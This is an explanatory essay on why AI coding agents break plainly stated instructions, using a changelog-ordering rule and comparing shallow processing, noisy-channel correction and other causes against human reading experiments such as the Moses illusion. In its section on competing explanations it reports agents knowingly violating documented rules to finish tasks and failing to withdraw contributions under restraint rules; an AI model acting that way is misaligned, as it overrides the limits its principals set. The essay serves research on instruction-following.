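# Shallow processing of instructions as a source of specification-following failures in AI agents

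## What shallow processing of instructions means, and what else could explain a missed rule

AI agents sometimes break a rule that their written instructions state plainly. One suggested cause is shallow processing: the agent interprets a sentence from its familiar outline and misses the word that makes it unusual, as people do when a question resembles one they already know. Suppose a software project keeps a changelog, a file that lists what changed in each version. Most projects put the newest entry at the top, but this project's standing instructions include the line "New changelog entries go at the bottom." A developer asks an agent to fix a bug and record the fix. The agent fixes the bug and writes a good entry, but puts it at the top.

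The agent may have misread the line, but at least six other causes could have put the entry in the same wrong place. These causes call for different remedies. For example, writing the line in capitals doesn't help an agent that never opened the file.

### How instructions reach an agent

An agent here is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. The model produces each step from a running text called its context. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes six sources of instructions in that text: the platform's built-in defaults, the system prompt in which a developer sets the agent's role and general behaviour, descriptions of tools, descriptions of reusable skills, project files, and the user's current request.

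The changelog rule is in a context file, a project file whose name depends on the tool (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, copilot-instructions.md). Its guidelines stay in force from one session to the next, as *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) describes. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public repositories that include such a file.

Products load instruction files differently. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads AGENTS.md before doing any work and assembles its chain of instructions once per run, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Claude Code inserts CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt and loads the CLAUDE.md files in subfolders only when the agent reads a file there. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes these files as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model decides,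 a developer has to write a hook, a script that runs at a fixed point. Without a hook, nothing blocks the agent from writing at the top of the changelog.

Other rules are in documents that the agent has to find and open itself. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) placed agents in simulated companies where a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, stored as a PDF, Word or HTML file, governed routine office work. The requests were short, and the rules that decided the outcome were in the handbook.

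A specification-following failure occurs when an agent breaks a requirement stated in its instructions, whether or not it completes the rest of the task. In the changelog case, the agent fixed the bug but put the entry in the wrong place. In one part of *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the end state and the final reply but violated an instruction. The share is high partly because the benchmark deliberately adds behavioural instructions to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve. Vague rules are a separate problem. Sharma distinguishes underspecified instructions, which are missing or too ambiguous to act on, from non-compliance with instructions that are clear enough. "Keep the changelog tidy" would be an underspecified instruction.

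A rule counts as unusual when it differs from what the agent would do by default. Where they could, Huang and colleagues tested this by running tasks without the rule on nine model builds. They labelled the rule as for or against the default when at least five of the nine agreed. For the remaining rules, they relied mostly on earlier hand labelling. The check matters because an agent can follow a rule by coincidence. If the project's line had read "at the top", an agent that ignored the whole file would have passed.

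### Three terms from research on human reading

In *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, Paape (2026) quotes Sanford and Sturt's 2002 definition of shallow processing: "each word in a sentence does not necessarily contribute its full meaning", and readers do not always combine the meanings completely. In the changelog example, the words "new changelog entries go at the" are enough to evoke the common convention of putting new entries at the top, and "bottom" adds too little to override it. The agent therefore interprets the instruction as the familiar convention instead of what is written.

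The broader theory of good-enough processing offers a reason for this. *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) reviews the account that people build representations of a sentence that suit their next task, which seldom requires them to prove they understood every word. *Good enough processing* (Frances, 2024) breaks the theory into the claims that readers leave ambiguities unresolved, rely on heuristics instead of full grammatical analysis, and process deeply only when the task demands it. Only 21 studies of healthy adults from 2002 to 2022 met the review's criteria for testing any of these claims directly, and Frances found the evidence mixed.

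A semantic illusion is a failure to notice a wrong word in a sentence despite having the knowledge to spot it. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people usually answer "two", often while knowing that it was Noah (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*). The definition requires this knowledge because someone who had never heard of Noah would just be mistaken. For an agent, the nearest equivalent to this knowledge is having the rule in its context and being able to state it correctly when asked. The cases differ in that a careful reader rejects "Moses" as an error but obeys "bottom", which is correct.

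### Seven ways to put the entry at the top

The simplest explanation is that the agent never opened the file. This is unlikely for a context file that loads automatically, but more plausible for a contributors' guide that the agent must look up, since coding agents rarely opened one unprompted in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026). Checking the log of file reads settles the question for any single run. However, agents also break rules they have read. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, agents read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs. They broke a permission rule in 29% of those runs, compared with 39% of the runs where they had not read it. Reading was not randomly assigned, so the ten-point gap only suggests that reading helps, but failure to read clearly can't explain most of the violations, which occurred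 in runs where the agent had read the guidance.

In shallow processing, the instruction was in the context, but the agent mistook it for the usual one. Sharma gives a realistic example similar to the changelog one. The instruction file for Microsoft's VS Code editor asks programmers to leave out the parentheses around a lone parameter in a certain kind of function. An agent might well write them anyway, because much of the code it learned from has them and the code would still run. Sharma offers this as an illustration, not an experiment. *ContextCov* distinguishes two causes that fit the example, and the stray parentheses would look the same under both. One is omission, where the agent does not attend to the constraint while writing, and the other is override, where it gives common local patterns or quick completion priority over the documented rule.

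Perhaps the agent registered "bottom" correctly but followed habit when making the edit. In that case it knew the rule but didn't use it, and some measurements inside models suggest this can happen. A similar question arises in research on people. Bader and Meng (2025), in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*, describe a dispute over whether readers give non-literal answers because they map form to meaning incorrectly, or because they understand the sentence properly and then go wrong in later, task-specific steps.

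An agent might also notice the word, judge it a slip and follow what it supposes the writer meant. Psycholinguists call this noisy-channel correction. In the model that Bader and Meng set out, a reader weighs how likely each possible intended message is against how likely it is that noise turned that message into the words received:

P(intended | received) ∝ P(intended) × P(intended → received)

For example, suppose that 95% of projects want new entries at the top, every project writes a rule about it, and one writer in a hundred types "top" when they mean "bottom" or the reverse. Out of 10,000 projects, 95 would have "bottom" in their rule by mistake and 495 would have it on purpose. A rule that says "bottom" would then have about a 16% chance of being a mistake, so a sensible reader follows it. If 99.5% of projects want the top, the chance rises to about 67%, and the same reader treats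 the rule as a mistake. Even that estimate is too high, because a project that follows the common practice has little reason to write the rule down.

People appear to be good at this sort of weighing. In *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, Qian and Levy (2026) had participants repair sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The repairs reflected both what a writer would plausibly mean and how often speakers make each kind of error. Researchers disagree about whether language models do anything similar. Paape considers it highly unlikely for models trained only to predict the next word, but deliberately excludes models with dialogue training or written reasoning, the kind current agents use.

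Some agents knowingly break a rule because following it would keep them from finishing the task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, built workplace tasks in which the agent could not both complete the job and keep the rule, and ran 12 open models on them. When the surrounding software kept pressing the agent to finish, agents violated rules placed in internal documents 1,016 times. In 98.3% of these violations, the rule's text had appeared in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. A judge model examined 98 of them and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason. Failure to notice the rule is a poor explanation for cases like these. In the plain changelog case, though, a conflict between the rule and the task is a weak explanation, because adding the entry at the bottom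 of the file doesn't make the task harder to finish. It would become a strong one if an automatic check rejected any change whose newest entry was not first. Restraint rules, which require an agent to refrain, stop or hand over, inherently create this conflict. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, agents added verification steps when told to, but none reliably withdrew a contribution.

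In a long session, the agent may follow the rule at first and break it later, putting three entries at the bottom and the fourth at the top. Sometimes the text of the rule is gone. Claude Code condenses long sessions, and Anthropic warns that this can remove instructions given only in conversation, whereas the main CLAUDE.md is reloaded from disk. In other cases the text remains but has less effect. *StateWise* (2026) reports a diagnostic on 240 dialogues in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, followed 88.7% of the constraints in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth. Current agents may do much better, but this pattern differs from misreading, because a model that misread the rule would tend to break it from the start.

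Finally, the agent may have been unable to do what the line required. For example, the changelog might be so long that the editing tool shows only its beginning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model describes the right algorithm for a problem and then fails to execute it. This kind of failure is hard to distinguish from one in which the model knows a rule but doesn't apply it. In one example from *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a very small model is asked to write two poems about dyed hair totaling at least 300 words. Its reasoning discusses the requirement, but the poems are still too short. The model may have stopped applying the requirement, or a model of that size may be unable to keep count of its words.

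### What each explanation predicts

If agents read rules shallowly, then when they miss a rule, they should follow the version they expected instead, and they should do so more often when the two versions are more alike. The agent should not mention that the rule is unusual. Highlighting the rule should help, because human readers represent a word in more detail when the sentence puts it in focus, as *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004) found. The agent should also be able to state the rule when asked, since it would then go back to the text. The table compares these predictions with those of the other explanations.

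| Explanation | Where wrong entries land | What makes misses more frequent | What the agent writes about the rule | Does highlighting the line help? | Can it state the rule when asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opened the file | At the top, by habit | A rule stored off the task's path | Nothing | No, but pointing to the file does | Only by opening the file then |
| Took the rule for the usual one (shallow processing) | At the top | Close resemblance to the usual rule | Nothing, or a wrong paraphrase ("entries go at the top") | Yes | Yes |
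| Registered the rule but did not use it | At the top, by habit | A strong habit, whatever the wording | Sometimes the correct rule | Perhaps | Yes |
| Judged the rule a slip | At the top | Close resemblance, and a slip that writers often make | Sometimes a remark that the line looks wrong | Yes, since few people emphasise a typo | Yes, perhaps with the "correction" |
| Put finishing the task above the rule | Wherever the task gets finished | Conflict with the goal, pressure to finish | Often the rule and a reason for overriding it | Little | Yes |
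| Followed it at first, lost it later | At the bottom early on, at the top later | A long session | The correct rule early, nothing later | Less than a late reminder | Only while the text remains in context |
| Could not do it | In varied places | A difficult edit | A correct plan, then a failed attempt | No | Yes |

None of these predictions is unique to shallow processing. Habit would put the entry at the top under almost every explanation in the table, so a match with the usual reading is mainly evidence against inability. The agent's silence is equally consistent with an unopened file or a forgotten rule. Once the file is in context, the agent's ability to state the rule rules out very little. The effect of resemblance is more useful, but noisy-channel correction also predicts it, and the benefit of highlighting is not unique to shallow processing either. Paape reports the same problem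 in humans. The competing accounts of certain illusions all predict that the plausibility of the mistaken reading matters, reading times have not distinguished between them, and more than one may be partly right.

A wrong paraphrase of the rule would be the most telling single sign of shallow processing. If the agent's reasoning contains the mistaken paraphrase "the project wants new entries at the top", the agent neither skipped the file nor knowingly overrode the rule, though it may have silently corrected what it took to be a slip in the file. Researchers can search for such signs. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a judge model first decides whether the response behind each violation refers to the rule, then classifies how the response treats it. A response that never mentions the rule is weaker evidence than a wrong paraphrase, because a model can register a rule without writing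 it down.

A model's answers to direct questions about its rules need similarly careful interpretation. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning raised compliance with a set of constraints from 4% to 90%, but the model became worse at reporting them. The model learned those constraints in training rather than reading them from a file in context, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that a model's ability to recite a rule can differ from its tendency to obey it.

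### Why a failure rate cannot show shallow processing

"Shallow" describes how an agent arrived at its interpretation, while a failure rate measures only how many entries ended up in the wrong place. If an agent misplaces 20 entries out of 100, any one of the seven explanations could account for all 20, or several could each account for some.

Published pass rates don't show which of these explanations is right. Huang and colleagues found that all 12 models they evaluated did 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points worse on rules that oppose the models' defaults than on rules overall. We would expect this gap if models take a rule to mean what such rules usually mean, but equally if they register the rule and act from habit, or if they correct what they take to be a mistake in it. Huang and colleagues state that their breakdown of failures describes what the broken rules demand and does not identify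 causes. Panavas and colleagues report that the best of thirty model configurations passed 36.2% of trials under strict grading. When they read through failed runs, they found different kinds of failure that a pass rate does not distinguish: agents obeyed requests that the handbook did not authorise, carried out a required check and then acted against its result, or lost the details of a rule along the way.

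Psycholinguists use error rates to study depth of processing. In *Degrees of processing and memory load*, Bohan, Sanford and Newlands use the likelihood that a reader detects an anomalous word to measure how deeply the reader processed it. They base their interpretation on a comparison of detection under high and low memory load. The changelog case allows a similar comparison. One group of runs gets "New changelog entries go at the bottom", and another gets "Keep the changelog in date order, oldest first". Both lines require the same edit, go against the same habit and have the same effect on the rest of the task, but only the first differs by a single word from the familiar rule that new entries go at the top. If agents miss the first line more often, strength of habit and difficulty of the edit cannot easily explain the difference. Noisy-channel correction still can, because a writer is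 more likely to write "bottom" instead of "top" by mistake than to write the whole second line by mistake.

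## Human experiments on missing a wrong word

The comparison between agents and human readers rests on a line of experiments that began in 1981, when Erickson and Mattson asked people the question about Moses and the ark. Participants saw questions one at a time on a computer screen, for five seconds each, and four of the questions contained a wrong name. Erickson and Mattson had warned everyone that some questions might be distorted and have no answer, and they also tested whether each participant knew the true facts. According to Speckmann and Unkelbach, people still answered the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time.

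That percentage rests on only four questions, but later studies have found the effect with dozens of questions and in several languages. Participants' ignorance of the facts explains little of it. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) point out in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* that when Speckmann and Unkelbach, in one of their experiments, dropped the trials on which participants failed the knowledge test, the illusion rate fell only from 54% to 52%.

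Many people who fall for the illusion insist afterwards that they never saw the wrong name. *Moses and the Ark*, Büttner's (2002) doctoral thesis reviewing the field, reports that Erickson and Mattson addressed this by having participants read the questions aloud before answering. Participants therefore took in the name at least as a sound, but the illusion persisted.

In a second experiment they replaced the questions with statements that participants had to judge true or false, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark." Illusory answers fell to 26.5%. Either of two changes could explain the drop. The name now came first, and participants were judging a statement, which invites more checking than a question because a question takes most of its content for granted. Later results suggest that the task mattered more than the position. Büttner presented the same content in both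 forms and found more illusions with questions. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans varied the position of the wrong word in true-or-false statements. In the figures Büttner collected from their 1997 study, people missed a closely related word 25.3% of the time when it was at the front and 24.2% when it was at the end.

### Partial matching and its rivals

Most researchers came to favour partial matching, an explanation that Reder and Kusbit proposed in 1991. On their account, people use the words of a question to search memory. "Animals", "each kind" and "ark" are enough to retrieve the stored story, including Noah. The person then compares some features of the concepts in the question and the story, rather than the exact words, and how much overlap is enough depends on the situation. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament patriarch, so he matches closely enough, and the person answers "two"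 from the stored story. Nixon would share too little with Noah to match.

Accepting an inexact match between a question and memory is usually helpful. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) argue in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* that people seldom meet a question in the same words in which they learned the fact, so a memory that required exact matches would fail constantly.

Reder and Kusbit reached this account by testing it against three others. The most obvious alternative is that people notice the error and answer helpfully anyway. To test this, Reder and Kusbit compared a literal task, in which the right response to a distorted question was "can't say", with a gist task, in which participants had to overlook small errors and answer "two". If people normally notice the error and choose to ignore it, the literal task should be easier, since they can stop once they notice it. But participants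 were slower and less accurate in the literal task. In one experiment, they got about 76% right in the gist task. In the literal task, they got 62% right when the question contained few words associated with the familiar fact and 42% when it contained many.

Speckmann and Unkelbach were not fully satisfied with this test, because the gist task may be easy only because it matches the low-effort way people read by default. They therefore gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, each with "can't say" as an option. A student who noticed the error could report it with one click and had no reason to be tactful. The students still picked the illusory answer on 49% of the distorted questions. Results from true-or-false statements also indicate that people miss the error rather than politely overlook it, since someone who noticed that a statement wrongly named Moses would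 have no cooperative reason to answer "true".

Reder and Kusbit also tested whether people miss the wrong word because they skim past it. When questions were displayed word by word, participants spent as much time on a wrong word they missed as on one they caught, or if anything more. To test whether people retrieve too little of the story to spot the mismatch, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the true facts just before the questions. This improved answers in general but only reduced the illusion rate from 35% to 31%.

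Support for partial matching was at first fairly weak, because it came from ruling out other explanations. Kamas and colleagues later found more direct evidence. Before some distorted questions, they asked another question that drew attention to a feature separating the wrong word from the right one. Illusions fell to 30%, compared with 42% after an irrelevant question and 41% after one that stressed what the two words had in common, as would be expected if the comparison works on features.

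People can miss a wrong word without neglecting a separate checking step. Reder and Cleeremans described a small neural network in 1990 that had learned correct statements such as the one about Noah. Because similar concepts activated overlapping sets of units, the network could complete the familiar statement even when its input contained Moses instead of Noah. However, it couldn't distinguish "I don't know" from "this can't be answered", so it modelled the gist task much better than detecting errors.

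It is less clear whether a missed word leaves any trace. Beucler and colleagues had 100 people answer questions within five seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, then answer again with as much time as they liked. Participants rejected 20% of the distorted questions at first and 36% on the second attempt, so more than half of the eventual successes didn't depend on slow reflection. Participants who fell for the illusion were also less confident than when they answered normal questions, even at the first attempt. This suggests they registered something, although a weak match could also lower confidence without the person ever recognising an error. Evidence from eye movements and brain responses is no more decisive. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, another thesis, found some signs that readers process anomalies they fail to report, but the effects were weak and need replication.

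### Resemblance in meaning, in sound and to the situation

If people accept a wrong word because its meaning overlaps with that of the expected one, they should miss it more often when the two are closer in meaning. Erickson and Mattson tested this by replacing Moses with Adam, Abraham and Nixon. Names closer in meaning to Noah produced more illusions, and Nixon produced none. Accounts of the exact rates differ: Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3% for the remaining names, the same figure as in the first experiment, while Büttner's table lists 35.8% for the basic version and 33.2% for the names chosen for similarity in meaning. The direction of the effect is not in doubt, because others have found it too. In a 1990 study by van Oostendorp and de Mul, people missed closely related names 29% of the time and distantly related ones 16%.

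A companion experiment by van Oostendorp and Kok is more informative because they created the relation instead of relying on what participants already knew. Participants first memorised pairs that linked concepts from the sentence to the wrong name. This training raised the illusion rate from 17% to 32% for distantly related names and from 30% to 44% for closely related names. A newly memorised association can therefore have some of the same effect as similarity in meaning.

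The evidence that similarity of sound causes the illusion is weaker. Büttner lists an average illusion rate of 13.5% for Erickson and Mattson's similar-sounding names, but the four individual rates were 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%, so one item produced nearly all of it. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* (Shafto and MacKay, 2000) tested names that overlap more. Its Armstrong question asks for the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accept the question, though they know that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician who never went to the moon. They accept it about as often as a Moses question with the same surrounding words, and Shafto and MacKay ruled out mishearing as the cause.

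A mega-Moses question combines both kinds of resemblance. For example, a question about the impeachment of Andrew Johnson might name Lyndon Johnson, who has the same surname and also became president after an assassination. In one experiment, people responded correctly to 91% of questions with an unrelated name, 70% of Moses questions and 51% of mega-Moses questions. Büttner doubts that sound is responsible for the Armstrong effect. Both Armstrongs were famous Americans, and the surname alone perfectly fits a question about the first moon landing. On that view, people check whether a word suits its place in the story.

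Barton and Sanford (1993) studied this kind of fit with a question that doesn't test stored facts. After a short passage about a plane crash, they asked where the survivors should be buried. Survivors are alive, so nobody should bury them, but many people suggested a place. Small changes in the wording had large effects on how many noticed the problem:

| Whom the question proposed to bury | Share who noticed the problem |
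|---|---|
| Survivors | 60% |
| The injured, wounded or maimed | 17.5% |
| The surviving injured, wounded or maimed | 66% |
| The surviving dead | 23% |

Readers often missed that injured people are alive, because the word "injured" presupposes this without stating it. The last row is more surprising because "surviving dead" is a contradiction within two words, yet most people missed it, presumably because a question about burial leads them to expect the word "dead". If readers worked out the meaning of each phrase before fitting it into the whole, they should have noticed the contradiction.

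Barton and Sanford then kept the word "survivors" and changed the accident. Depending on the phrasing, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem after a plane crash, and between 73% and 93% after a bicycle accident. Readers expect a burial much less after a bicycle accident, so the rest of the sentence no longer makes the wrong word easy to miss. Noisy-channel correction would also predict this, because a question about burying people after a plane crash is probably a badly worded question about victims, whereas the same question after a bicycle accident makes less sense under any reading.

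In a further experiment, adding irrelevant details to the story made no significant difference to detection, but adding details that helped readers answer the question did. When the passage mentioned that the survivors were mostly European, which bears on where to bury them, detection fell from 76% to 49%. Apparently, once readers had enough information to answer, they read the word "survivors" only cursorily.

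### Misreading sentences in which every word is right

Because "bottom" in the changelog rule is correct, a closer human comparison is with sentences that contain no mistake but say something unusual.

Ferreira (2003) played people sentences such as "The dog was bitten by the man" and asked them to name either the doer or the one acted on. *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough* (Cutter, Paterson and Filik) reports that accuracy was about 96% when the doer came first, as in "The man bit the dog", whether or not the event was plausible. For passives and similar sentences, accuracy was about 86% when the event was plausible and about 72% when it was implausible. When people got the implausible ones wrong, they reported the more likely event, such as the dog biting the man.

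Ferreira attributed this to two shortcuts. One takes the first noun as the doer, and the other combines the words into whatever event is most likely in the real world. The first shortcut can mislead people on its own, which would explain why they sometimes get even plausible passives wrong. When both give the same wrong answer, errors become more common. People had no trouble with "it was the man who bit the dog", a form that Ferreira and Patson note is much rarer than the passive, so unfamiliar grammar does not explain the errors.

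Almost everyone misreads the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which Wason and Reich described in 1979. Most people take it as sound medical advice. But "No missile is too small to be banned" means that every missile should be banned, however small, and by the same pattern, the first sentence means that every head injury should be ignored, however trivial. Fewer than one in ten of Wason and Reich's participants interpreted it correctly. Many people still hear the sensible meaning even after someone has explained the literal one.

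Researchers have offered three explanations:

- **Shallow processing.** The sentence contains several negative elements ("no", "too", "trivial", "ignored"), and combining them overloads working memory. Readers stop combining and rely on the main words and what they know about head injuries.
- **Noisy-channel correction.** Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023) proposed that readers treat the wording as a slip. A writer who meant "too trivial to be treated" could easily have lost track of the negatives.
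- **A stored idiom.** Fortuin (2014) argued that "No X is too Y to Z" has become a fixed pattern with a conventional meaning that doesn't follow from its parts. On this view, readers who hear sensible advice have understood correctly and there is no processing failure to explain.

The first two explanations are nearly opposite. In shallow processing the reader skips part of the normal work, whereas in noisy-channel correction the reader does extra work to recover what the writer meant. Both lead to the same final interpretation, and the data so far fit both. People misread such sentences more when the literal meaning is implausible, but plausibility guides the reader under either account. Additional negatives strengthen the illusion, which could reflect a heavier load on memory or more opportunities for a slip. Eye-tracking shows no slowdown at the point where the literal meaning should start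 to cause trouble. This fits with the reader never working out that meaning, or retrieving an idiom whole, but a quick and automatic correction might not slow reading measurably either.

The illusion also occurs in Danish, German and Greek. The third explanation would therefore require an idiom in each of these languages, which makes it less simple but doesn't refute it. To test between the other two explanations, one could keep the sentence fixed and change who readers think wrote it. Readers who correct slips should do so less often when they think the writer is careful. But they may also read a careful writer more closely, so the test would not clearly separate the two explanations.

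### Misreading the sentence or misremembering it

Bader and Meng objected in 2018 that Ferreira's participants may have made their mistakes only when answering the question afterwards. In their account, people name the doer by searching a correct but fragile memory of the sentence, and they retrieve the wrong noun because they rely on cues such as "doers usually come first" and "dogs usually bite".

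To test this, Bader and Meng asked people to judge quickly whether sentences were plausible. Anyone who misreads "The dog was bitten by the man" as a dog biting a man should call it plausible. Participants were highly accurate on all types of sentence, including implausible passives. Gibson and colleagues had earlier asked people to read sentences such as "The girl was kicked by the ball" and answer comprehension questions, such as whether the girl kicked something. People made more errors on passive sentences than on active ones, but only by 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points across three experiments. The large effect seems to depend on asking who did what to whom.

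Cutter and colleagues tested comprehension without asking readers about the sentence. People read "It was the king that was executed by the peasant" and then a second sentence, in which either the peasant rode back to the countryside or the king rode back to his castle. Because the person executed can't ride anywhere, readers who understood the first sentence should have trouble when the king rides back, while those who swapped the roles should have trouble when the peasant does. For comparison, other versions of the text began with "It was the peasant that executed the king", which should cause no confusion. If people misread passives, the second sentence should affect them differently after the two openings.

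Cutter and colleagues tested 60 young adults and 60 people aged 65 or over, who pressed a key to move through the text phrase by phrase. The form of the first sentence made no such difference, and the results were 20 to 25 times more likely if it had no such effect than if it did. Readers did slow down when the text said that the executed king set off for his castle, so they were following the story and knew who had died.

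This is good evidence against frequent misreading, but readers could still misread occasionally. Even in Ferreira's experiments, people got most implausible passives right. If readers misread only a small share of the sentences, the average effect on reading time would be small, and a Bayesian comparison with a default prior tends to favour "no effect" when the effect is small.

Ferreira and Patson responded to the general worry about questioning by pointing to garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader into a wrong analysis. When people read "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib" and are asked whether Mary bathed the baby, most say yes, though the sentence says that she bathed herself while the baby played. The question itself might suggest the mistake, so Patson and colleagues asked people to recall the sentence instead, and most still recalled that Mary bathed the baby.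 This result answers the objection about leading questions, but recall also tests memory, and garden-path sentences are not passives.

Ferreira and Patson also cite evidence collected during reading. When people read a sentence in which a fox shot a poacher, van Herten and colleagues (2005) found a brain response that usually accompanies a problem with grammar, rather than the one that usually accompanies a word with an unlikely meaning. It was as if readers had first assembled the sensible event, in which the poacher shot the fox, and then found that the word order contradicted it. So the shortcut may well operate during reading without determining what the reader finally understands.

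For passives, the objection seems convincing to me for now, at least against the claim that people often take the wrong meaning from the sentence. It is much weaker against the Moses and survivors studies, because there the wrong word is in the question people are answering, and they don't have to recall an earlier sentence.

### What an instruction would need to share with these sentences

The best-supported finding is that people can know a fact, read a word that conflicts with it and still respond as if they had read the expected word. They do this more often when the two words are closely related and the rest of the sentence fits a familiar story. It is still unclear whether they leave the meaning incomplete or silently repair it.

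An instruction could meet both of these conditions. The effect also occurs with words other than names. In a pilot study with 15 people, Büttner replaced names, nouns, verbs and adjectives, sometimes with opposites such as "decreases" for "increases", and found no reliable difference between the word classes. The illusion rate was low throughout, at about 6%, perhaps partly because participants saw three versions of each sentence.

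People can answer "two" to the Moses question without using the name, but nobody can follow the changelog rule, "New changelog entries go at the bottom", without choosing where to put the entry. "Bottom" is also the main point of that sentence. An instruction closer to the Moses question would be "After adding your entry at the bottom of the changelog, raise the version number", which mentions the unusual requirement in passing and seems to ask for something else. If agents miss rules for the same reason people miss wrong words, they should miss "bottom" more often in the second instruction than in the first.

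The consequences of an error also differ. Participants in these studies usually lost nothing by overlooking a word. Payment for correct answers, harder-to-read text and expertise all reduce the illusion to some extent. Most importantly, participants in most of the experiments answered questions or judged statements rather than following instructions. The question in the survivors study is the closest to an instruction because it is about what somebody should do, but participants only had to name a place. No participants carried out a written procedure in which one correct step went against custom, which would be the closest human counterpart to an agent editing the changelog.

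## Human experiments on what makes people read more closely

How often people miss a wrong word depends on how the sentence presents it and on what they are trying to do. Psychologists have tested several changes that might make readers more careful, such as stressing the word, paying for correct answers or printing the text in a hard-to-read font. If agents miss unusual rules because they process them shallowly, some of the changes that help people should help agents too. A few of these effects are well supported, but others were tested on only a few dozen people with a single trick question.

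### Stressing the wrong word

The most direct approach is to put the wrong word in linguistic focus, the part of a sentence that carries its main point. Brédart and Modolo did this in French in 1988, asking people to judge statements true or false. Some statements stressed the name by opening with "It was Moses who", while others stressed the number, as in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". In the figures Büttner collected, people missed the wrong name 9.2% of the time when it was in focus and 34.1% of the time when something else was.

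The second form is also grammatically harder, which could explain part of the gap. In a 1989 study, Brédart and Docquier therefore kept the word order the same and used capitals and underlining to stress either the wrong name or another word. The illusion rates were 13.5% and 31.7%, similar to the earlier ones.

Grammar can also make a word less prominent. In a 1987 study, Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs. One sentence about bloodletting named rats instead of leeches, either in the main clause or in a subordinate clause that seemed to add a passing detail. According to Büttner's figures, people caught 80% of errors in main clauses and 69% in subordinate clauses. When "and" joined two equal clauses, they caught 78% or 79% wherever the error was, so its position in the sentence doesn't explain the difference. This is relevant to the instruction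 "After adding your entry at the bottom of the changelog, raise the version number", which puts the unusual requirement in a subordinate clause.

Focus also affects how well people notice that a word has changed. In experiments that Frances describes in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, a word in the text changed either to a related word ("cider" to "beer") or to an unrelated one ("cider" to "music"). People had trouble spotting changes between related words when the word was out of focus. "Top" and "bottom" are also related words.

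### Better detection or more suspicion

A high detection rate can be misleading, because someone who calls every statement false will catch every error without reading any of them. Kamas and colleagues point out that Brédart and Modolo's design had no matching true statements, such as "It was Noah who took two animals of each kind on the Ark." Stressing a name may have made people suspicious of it whether or not it was wrong.

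To separate the two effects, Kamas and colleagues asked both distorted and normal questions and applied signal detection analysis. They took the share of distorted questions that a person correctly rejected (H, for hits) and the share of normal questions that the person wrongly rejected (F, for false alarms). The standard formula for their measure of sensitivity, when H is at least as large as F, is:

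A′ = 1/2 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

A′ is 0.5 for someone who can't tell distorted questions from normal ones and 1 for someone who always can. Bias, measured separately, is how readily a person calls any question distorted. The table gives the results of the experiments, each compared with a control condition.

| Change from the control condition | Illusion rate, control → changed | Sensitivity (A′), control → changed | More ready to reject any question? |
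|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name in capitals in facts studied beforehand | 29% → 24% | 0.888 → 0.896 | No reliable change |
| Only watching for errors, without answering | 37% → 38% | 0.792 → 0.827 | Yes |
| Critical word in capitals in the question | 36% → 23% | 0.791 → 0.831 | Yes |
| The same, counting only facts the person knew | 32% → 27% | 0.831 → 0.864 | Yes |
| Earlier question about a feature that sets the wrong word apart | 42% → 30% | 0.792 → 0.836 | No reliable change |

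Capitals in the question made people better at spotting errors, but also more suspicious. In the first of the two experiments, people wrongly rejected 9% of normal questions, up from 4%. Even with the wrong word in capitals, people missed about a quarter of the errors. Mentioning the capitals in the instructions made no difference.

There is therefore good evidence that focus makes people notice more errors, but some of the gain comes from readers being more suspicious. An agent would make the equivalent of a false alarm if it treated an ordinary rule as unusual because someone had written it in capitals. An experiment on emphasis would need to include ordinary rules in capitals as controls.

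### Whether effort is enough

People who only had to watch for errors are a good test of effort, because they didn't also have to search for an answer. They took longer over each question and still missed 38% of the errors. Kamas and colleagues conclude that people can't easily become more sensitive by trying, but their evidence doesn't rule out that effort helps a little. Sensitivity rose by 0.035, about as much as it did with capitals. The rise wasn't statistically significant, but this experiment compared two groups of about 26 people, which usually makes a small effect harder to detect than comparing each person's results in both conditions, as the experiments with capitals did.

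The clearest improvement came from the earlier question about a distinguishing feature. Asking people which sea Moses parted made them better at noticing that he didn't belong on the ark, without making them reject normal questions more often. The question only brought to mind a fact about Moses that isn't true of Noah; it didn't warn them about the next question or point to a word in it. The equivalent for the changelog might be a sentence about how this project's order differs from the usual one, instead of "BOTTOM" in capitals.

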